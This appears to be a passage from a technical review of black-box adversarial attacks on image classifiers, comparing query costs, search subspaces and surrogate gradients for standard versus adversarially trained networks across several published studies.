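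Javeri and colleagues report consistent figures for undefended models. With a limit of 1,000 queries and a maximum-norm budget of 0.05, the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions* fooled a ResNet-50 on 87.05% of images with a mean of 252 queries, and a ViT-B/16 on 76.46% with a mean of 320.

Djilani and colleagues don't report query counts, but their comparison of two ResNet-50s is still useful. Because the networks share an architecture, the drop from 79% to 16% between them is most likely due to training.

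### A fairer comparison

All of these experiments give both models the same ε. That is useful for deciding which model to deploy, but it doesn't show why attacks need more queries on the adversarially trained model, because an adversarial example within ε is harder to find when the decision boundary is further from the input.

Zheng and colleagues' results support the idea that an image's distance from the decision boundary also matters within a single model. Some images resisted every query attack they tried, and one important reason was that those images were far from the boundary.

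To take distance out of the comparison, an experimenter could scale the budget to each image and each model:

1. Take a standard and an adversarially trained network of the same architecture, and keep the images that both classify correctly.
2. For each image and each network, find the smallest adversarial distance r with the best white-box attacks available.
3. Set the budget to a fixed multiple of r. With ε = 2r, α is about 0.5 everywhere, and every image has an adversarial example well inside the budget.
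4. Run the same query attack on both networks with a high limit, and plot the share of all images solved against the number of queries.

For example, if an image's nearest adversarial example were 0.5/255 away on the standard model and 5/255 away on the adversarially trained one, the budgets would be 1/255 and 10/255. Any remaining difference in queries would have to come from something other than distance, such as curvature or gradient directions that are harder to guess.

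This measurement takes fewer runs with label-only attacks, since they don't need a perturbation budget in advance. RayS and similar attacks keep track of the shortest successful perturbation found so far. One could divide its length by the smallest distance, r, after every query and see from a single run how many queries the attack took to get within two or three times r. Square Attack and SignHunter use the whole perturbation budget on every proposal, so they would need a new run for each multiple.

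White-box attacks only give an upper limit on r, so if they do worse on one network, the budgets there will be too generous. Budgets on the standard model could also be smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file. This doesn't matter in a laboratory, where the network accepts any pixel value between 0 and 1, but many real services accept only image files.

None of the studies above set the budget this way. Dividing Square Attack's successes by AutoAttack's comes closest, because it leaves out the images with no known adversarial example, but it doesn't equalise α among the rest. On the adversarially trained ResNet-50, many of the 44% of images that AutoAttack fooled probably had their nearest adversarial example close to the edge of the budget, while on a standard model nearly all images have one far inside it. These data are therefore not enough to tell whether distance explains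 all of the gap between 79% and 37% or only part of it.

### Raising the query cost without changing the gradients

A defence can make attacks need more queries without changing the classifier or its gradients. In October 2026, Javeri and colleagues proposed one called gradient confusion, which alters only the probabilities the classifier returns. For each query, the defence computes the true gradient of the difference between the top two probabilities. It then looks for a nearby list of probabilities whose difference appears to slope in another direction, while keeping the same class on top. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries fell from 99.38% to 30.71%. The mean number of queries per successful attack also fell, from 112 to 11, because the attack now succeeded only on images that needed very few queries. Counting each failure as 1,000 queries, the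 mean per image rose from 118 to 696.

It is less clear why the defence works so well. Over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images, the apparent gradient differed from the true gradient by only about 25° to 28° on average. An attacker who followed it would still get at least 88% of the true slope, and by the square law should need at most about 30% more queries. The altered probabilities presumably mislead the attack in some other way, for example by hiding small improvements.

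The tests against attackers who know about the defence are also weak. One of the two adaptive attacks averages ten replies to each query to cancel out random noise, but this defence has no randomness, so nine of the ten replies are redundant. On the ViT-B/16, both adaptive attacks did worse (24.04% and 30.12%) than ordinary Square Attack (33.83%). A more obvious attack would ignore the probabilities and use only the predicted label. The defence never changes that label, so a label-only attack would run exactly as it does on the undefended model. One such attack, ADBA, fooled Liu and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network on 98% of images within 1,000 queries, compared with 20% for their adversarially trained network.

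## Does searching in a small shared subspace still save queries?

If adversarial training destroys gradient directions that different images share, searching only along those directions should save many queries on a standard model and few or none on an adversarially trained one. Comparing these savings is a better test than comparing the models' query counts. By the query estimate, searching a subspace of n dimensions with captured fraction ρ divides the number of queries by ρ²d/n, regardless of the distance to the decision boundary, as long as the attack can succeed within the subspace. One model can therefore be much harder to attack than another even if the subspace reduces the queries for both by the same factor.

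### A search space learned from another model

Liu and colleagues, in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (from a different group than DPAttack), come closest to this test. They mostly use the label-only attack HopSkipJump and change only where its random probes come from:

1. Take a surrogate, here a standard DenseNet-121, and compute its gradients on 9,000 ImageNet images that the attack will not target.
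2. Multiply each gradient by a map of the pixels that matter most to the surrogate's decision. (Four ways of making these maps worked about equally well.)
3. Train an autoencoder to compress and rebuild the gradients.
4. During the attack, draw random numbers in the compressed space, pass them through the decoder and use the resulting patterns as probes.

The same decoder serves every image. The table gives the median distortion, the Euclidean length of the smallest adversarial perturbation found, over 100 images per model:

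| Model | Plain attack | Learned probes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard ResNet-50 | 2.64 | 0.82 | 3.2 |
| Birds, standard ResNet-50 without pretraining | 1.81 | 0.58 | 3.1 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 trained with TRADES | 2.95 | 0.88 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, standard Vision Transformer | 1.63 | 1.07 | 1.5 |
| ImageNet, standard EfficientNet | 2.05 | 1.40 | 1.5 |
| Cars, standard ResNet-34 | 2.94 | 2.51 | 1.2 |

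TRADES is a variant of adversarial training. Its loss is the ordinary loss on the unmodified image plus a penalty on how far the predicted probabilities can move when an attacker perturbs the image within the budget. The weight on the penalty sets the trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

On the bird dataset, the learned probes helped as much against the TRADES model as against the standard models. The ratio varied far more between datasets than between training methods. Taken at face value, this is evidence against the idea that adversarial training removes the directions that attackers exploit.

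Under the square law, dividing the distortion by 3.2 is equivalent to using about 3.2², or ten, times as many queries. The one query comparison that Liu and colleagues report agrees with this. On the pretrained standard bird model, the plain attack took about 10,000 queries to lower accuracy to 66% at a Euclidean budget of 2, while the attack with learned probes took fewer than 1,000. They give no such figure for the TRADES model. The square law would predict about an elevenfold saving there, but it is only a rough guide because HopSkipJump takes many steps and makes a new estimate at each one.

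### How robust was the TRADES model?

The TRADES model was hardly more robust than the standard ones, so it is a poor test of what adversarial training does. Liu and colleagues trained it with a Euclidean budget of 5, but the learned probes found adversarial examples within a distance of 0.88 for half of the images and within 2 for 76%. A model robust to perturbations of length 5 should have withstood nearly all of these. Either the training largely failed or its budget used a different pixel scale.

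Going by the shortest perturbations found, the TRADES model's boundary was only 7% further away than the pretrained standard model's, but about 50% further than that of the standard model without pretraining. Liu and colleagues don't say which comparison is right. If training barely changed the model's robustness, it may have barely changed its gradients too, in which case we would expect a similar saving in queries.

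Two ImageNet models with proper adversarial training under the maximum norm offer a better test. At a budget of 4/255, the learned probes lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 58% to about 47%, and that of a WideResNet from 76% to about 59%. These drops look small next to the bird model's fall from 66% to 20%. The paper rounds median distortions to two decimals, too coarsely to show how much they fell. For the ResNet-18, the reported median went from 0.02 to 0.01, so the ratio between the unrounded values could be anywhere from 1 to 5.

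But the attack on the ResNet-18 could hardly have succeeded on more images. Djilani and colleagues attacked the same network with AutoAttack at the same budget and succeeded on 50.53% of images, so about 49% of images probably have no adversarial example within that budget. The plain attack fooled the network on 42 of 100 images, and the learned probes raised that to about 53, slightly more than AutoAttack's rate would predict (the standard error with 100 images is about 5 points). On the standard Vision Transformer, where almost every image should be vulnerable at a Euclidean budget of 2, the learned probes lowered accuracy from 39% to 20%, so they found only about half of the adversarial examples that the plain attack had missed.

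The small drop on the ResNet-18 therefore doesn't show that the learned probes stopped working. It also doesn't show how many queries they saved, because both figures come from the end of long runs. A plot of accuracy against queries for an adversarially trained model would settle this, but the paper plots accuracy against the perturbation budget for these models instead.

### Is the learned space a shared subspace?

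The decoder isn't linear, so its outputs don't form a subspace. The attack adds up many of these outputs, and the sum of even two can be a pattern that the decoder could never produce. To test a linear subspace, Liu and colleagues computed the leading 9,024 principal components of the same 9,000 surrogate gradients. That is more components than images, so they may have treated the colour channels separately. Probes from this subspace did about as well as the plain attack and much worse than probes from the decoder.

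This result is surprising if standard models really do share a small set of gradient directions. The subspace has 9,024 of the 150,528 dimensions, or 6%. By the query estimate, searching it saves nothing only if it contains about 6% of the target's squared gradient length, as a random subspace of that size would. Even if only 50 of the components had held half of that squared length, the attack should have needed about eight times fewer queries, although it spread its probes over all 9,024.

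There are more ordinary explanations. With so few images for so many dimensions, most of the components probably describe individual surrogate gradients and have little to do with new images. The target is also a different network from the surrogate, so its gradients might share directions that the surrogate's don't. Still, the comparison shows that the success of a learned search space doesn't prove that the gradients lie close to a low-dimensional linear subspace.

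Liu and colleagues varied the images used to train the autoencoder and attacked the bird network that had no pretraining. The plain attack's median distortion was 1.81. It fell to about 0.6 when the autoencoder was trained on 9,000 ImageNet images, and to 0.72 with only 1,000. Training on photographs of cars gave about 0.8, and photographs of human faces about 0.76. From gradients computed on faces, the autoencoder can learn that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, but not much about how a network tells one bird from another. Liu and colleagues suggest a similar explanation when they attribute the transfer to low-level features that all natural images share.

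The decoder's design would provide some of this even without training. It builds each probe by enlarging a small grid of numbers in four stages and blending neighbouring values at each stage. One control would be to enlarge a small grid of random numbers with ordinary image software. If this saved nearly as many queries, the saving would come from smoothness and have little to do with any surrogate.

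### Searching with small pictures

Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Hard-label Manifolds*, tried almost exactly this. They searched among perturbations of 16 by 16 pixels and enlarged each one to the 32 by 32 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values. This reduces the search from 3,072 dimensions to 768, and the subspace is linear and the same for every image. The targets were a standard network and an adversarially trained one from Mądry's group. The table gives HopSkipJump's success rate in per cent on 100 images at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255:

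| Queries | Standard, full size | Standard, small pictures | Adversarially trained, full size | Adversarially trained, small pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88 | 82 | 15 | 25 |
| 8,000 | 100 | 94 | 26 | 31 |
| 14,000 | 100 | 97 | 27 | 32 |

Searching in the subspace helped against the adversarially trained network and slightly hurt against the standard one, the opposite of what we would expect if shared directions had been lost. On the adversarially trained network, the attack with small pictures did about as well with 4,000 queries as the full-size attack did with 8,000. The rise from 15% to 25% is a little under two standard errors, so chance may account for part of it.

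Maiya and colleagues observed that adversarial training shifts CIFAR-10 gradients towards low frequencies. This shift explains the pattern well, because enlarged small pictures contain mostly low frequencies. These pictures span a quarter of the dimensions, so searching their subspace saves queries only if it contains more than a quarter of the gradient's squared length. A twofold saving would correspond to about half. On ImageNet, standard networks' gradients already favour lower frequencies, so the same subspace might well help attacks on standard models too, and the reversal may be specific to CIFAR-10.

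Garcia and colleagues report gains in query efficiency of up to 28% for HopSkipJump and 76% for Sign-OPT against robust models. Sign-OPT is another label-only attack, which tests whether a small change of direction brings the boundary closer. The 28% may refer to the average distortion at 4,000 queries, which fell from 0.09 to 0.07 on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. No CIFAR-10 result matches the 76%. Sign-OPT fooled the adversarially trained network on only 2% or 3% of images with or without small pictures, and small pictures raised its average distortion at 4,000 queries from 0.33 to 0.37. On the standard network, they lowered its success rate from 52% to 21%.

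The larger gains came on ImageNet, where Garcia and colleagues report success rates 1.4 times as high for HopSkipJump and 2.1 times as high for Sign-OPT at 8,000 queries. But their robust ImageNet model was a ResNet-50 with randomized smoothing and no adversarial training. Randomized smoothing favours smooth perturbations because it suppresses fine detail in the gradient.

Coarsening the search in RayS made almost no difference, because the attack already starts by flipping signs in large blocks before moving to smaller ones. RayS fooled the adversarially trained network on 33% of images within 4,000 queries, more than either version of HopSkipJump.

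### An argument from information theory

Garcia and colleagues offer an explanation for why a reduced search should work well on robust models. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

1. The natural images determine what the model learns and hence its gradient, and the attacker's estimate depends on the images only through that gradient.
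2. Under this condition, the data processing inequality holds: I(images; estimate) can't exceed I(images; gradient).
3. Robust models have gradients that resemble objects, so I(images; gradient) may be larger for them.
4. The attacker's estimate should therefore also contain more information about the images, which keeps the search close to natural-looking changes.

The last step doesn't follow, because the inequality gives only an upper limit, and the quantity it bounds need not rise when the limit does. For example, if the model's outputs were pure noise, the estimate would contain no information about the images, whatever the gradient looked like.

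They support the argument with a calculation for two classes of normally distributed data and a linear classifier. The mutual information was higher in low dimensions, provided the classifier had many training points, and a larger robustness budget increased it further. With the fewest training points, the budget made no difference. But the formula has a single data coordinate, and the dimension affects it only through the amount of noise and the number of training points. An attacker who searches among small images changes neither, because the model has already been trained on full-size images.

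The experiments do show that the reduced search leaves images looking more natural. Garcia and colleagues measured the distance from the original images with a version of the Fréchet Inception Distance, and it fell from 3.57 to 0.68 for HopSkipJump on the adversarially trained network at 4,000 queries. The drop could be because enlarged perturbations are smooth and somewhat smaller, so it is weak evidence about what can be learned from the gradient.

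### Directions shared between models at one image

A search space can also be specific to one image. An attacker with surrogate models can compute their gradients at the image under attack and search along them. This works if different models have similar gradients at the same image, even if the gradients at different images have nothing in common.

*Subspace Attack* introduced this method for score-based attacks. At each step, the attacker picks a surrogate at random, switches off some of its units at random for variety, and computes its gradient at the current image. The attacker then queries the target twice to determine how far to follow that direction. The surrogates for CIFAR-10 were trained on only 2,000 images, none of which were used to train the target.

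In a preliminary experiment, reducing the dimension didn't help by itself. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, searching in a random subspace of more than about 500 dimensions took as many queries as searching in one of 2,000, and failed about as often. The query estimate predicts this for random subspaces. Subspaces made of surrogate gradients contained more of the target's gradient than random ones of the same size, and searches in them failed much less often.

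The table compares the method with the bandit attack from *Prior Convictions*, on which it builds. Means and medians are over successful attacks:

| Target | Bandit attack: mean, median | Bandit attack: failures (%) | With surrogate gradients: mean, median | With surrogate gradients: failures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard WideResNet | 713, 266 | 1.2 | 392, 60 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, standard Inception v3 | 887, 222 | 4.2 | 462, 96 | 1.1 |
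| ImageNet, Inception v3 after ensemble adversarial training | 931, 270 | 3.2 | 607, 96 | 2.6 |

Although all the surrogates were standard models, their gradients cut the median number of queries by a factor of 2.8 on the adversarially trained Inception v3, compared with 2.3 on the standard one. The mean improved a little less than on the standard model. These results may not extend to models trained with PGD, because this model was trained with ensemble adversarial training, which gives weak protection. Both attacks fooled it on about 97% of images, so its boundary can't have moved far.

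### Standard and robust surrogates

The evidence for models trained with PGD comes from Djilani and colleagues. Most of the attacks they tested are transfer attacks, which compute a perturbation on a surrogate and submit it to the target without any search. Success rates dropped most strikingly for LGV, which briefly retrains the surrogate at a high learning rate, saves copies along the way and attacks them all. With a standard surrogate and a budget of 4/255, LGV fooled a standard ResNet-50 on 87.39% of images and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on 2.17%. In a separate comparison of two ResNet-50s, its success rate fell from 90.11% on the standard model to 1.33% on the adversarially trained one.

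This drop partly reflects the effect of distance, so it doesn't show that standard and robust models have unrelated gradients. For example, if the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.1 with the target's, the attack succeeds on a standard target with a required alignment α of 0.05 but fails on a robust one with an α of 0.7. The success rate can therefore fall sharply even if the surrogate predicts both targets' gradients equally well.

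Changing the surrogate while keeping the target removes the effect of distance, because α stays the same. Djilani and colleagues did this with standard and robust versions of a WideResNet-101. The success rates in per cent were:

| Attack | Standard target, standard surrogate | Standard target, robust surrogate | Robust target, standard surrogate | Robust target, robust surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
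| PGD with momentum | 51.62 | 15.96 | 0.98 | 12.44 |
| Ghost networks | 49.36 | 17.95 | 1.13 | 14.15 |
| LGV | 87.39 | 81.34 | 2.17 | 2.78 |
| Universal perturbation | 7.11 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| TREMBA | 89.56 | 67.54 | 4.06 | 10.58 |

(The standard target is the ResNet-50 and the robust one the ResNet-18. TREMBA, described below, used several surrogates at once.)

PGD with momentum was over twelve times as successful on the robust target when the surrogate was also robust. Across all attacks and four robust targets, robust surrogates raised the success rate by about 6.5 percentage points on average (the paper gives both 6.49 and 6.42). Against the standard target, they lowered it by 35.19 points. Robust and standard models evidently share directions mainly with models of their own kind.

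LGV is an exception, but the reason for it supports this. Its retraining destroyed the robust surrogate's robustness, leaving every saved copy with zero accuracy under AutoAttack. The ghost-network attack, which only randomly rescales some of the surrogate's connections, left it with 51.54%. Both attacks started from the same robust network, but LGV's copies transferred well to the standard target and poorly to the robust one, as standard surrogates do.

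### Do robust models' gradients resemble one another more?

Djilani and colleagues also computed the cosine between the loss gradients of each surrogate and each target on 1,000 ImageNet images. Robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than to those of standard ones, even when the models had very different architectures and sizes.

Transfer rates can mislead about whether two robust models are more alike than two standard ones. Standard surrogates fooled the standard target about four times as often as robust surrogates fooled the robust target, but fooling the standard target required far less gradient alignment. *Subspace Attack* cites earlier work in which perturbations transferred between models whose gradients were nearly perpendicular.

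Aggarwal and colleagues found α below 0.5 on only about 15% of CIFAR-10 images, which allows a rough guess at how closely the robust pair must have been aligned. If the robust ResNet-18 has a similar spread of α, a perturbation that fools it on 12% of images achieves almost half of the largest possible change in the score. That would be high agreement for two networks with different architectures. The guess relies on figures from another dataset, but it fits the finding that robust models' gradients follow the visible object, which is the same for every model given the photograph.

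This resemblance is between models at one image. The universal perturbation, a single pattern for all images, is the only attack in the table that depends on different images sharing a direction. Making this pattern on a robust surrogate gave no gain against the robust target (0.83% and 0.79%), while the image-specific attack gained more than elevenfold. Robust models therefore seem to resemble each other at each image without having one direction in common across images. This is only limited evidence against a shared subspace, because a single pattern would need a cosine of at least α with each image's gradient. If α is around 0.5, one direction would have to contain a quarter of the squared gradient length. A subspace of a few hundred shared directions could exist without any one of them containing that much.

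### When a learned search space fails

TREMBA is the attack in this comparison most like Liu and colleagues' attack. It trains a generator on the surrogates to turn a short list of numbers into a perturbation, then queries the target to find the best list. With standard surrogates, TREMBA fooled the standard ResNet-50 on 89.56% of images, but an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 3.56%.

Giving TREMBA more queries hardly helped. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the number of queries from about 4,000 per image, its success rate on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 3.56% to only 5.24%. Square Attack had reached 16% on the same network with 1,000 queries, so adversarial examples existed, but TREMBA's generator could not produce most of them. This is the expected result when α is greater than ρ.

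A greater distance to the boundary raises α, so it could cause this failure without any change in ρ. But the choice of surrogates also affected the result. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, robust surrogates raised TREMBA's success rate from 4.06% to 10.58%, so the search space learned from standard models had been missing useful directions. Square Attack still had a higher success rate, at 20.58%.

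The learned probes of Liu and colleagues did well on the same ResNet-18, even though their surrogate was also a standard model, because their attack restricts the search less than TREMBA does. TREMBA's perturbation must be a single output of its generator. HopSkipJump, the attack that uses the probes, starts from a heavily changed image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original, choosing its direction from sums of many decoder outputs. Its final perturbation can therefore lie well outside anything the decoder produces, and a rough guide to smooth directions is useful to it on almost any image model. An attack that can't leave its search space, such as TREMBA, needs that space to contain much more of the gradient, and the required share is much larger on an adversarially trained model.
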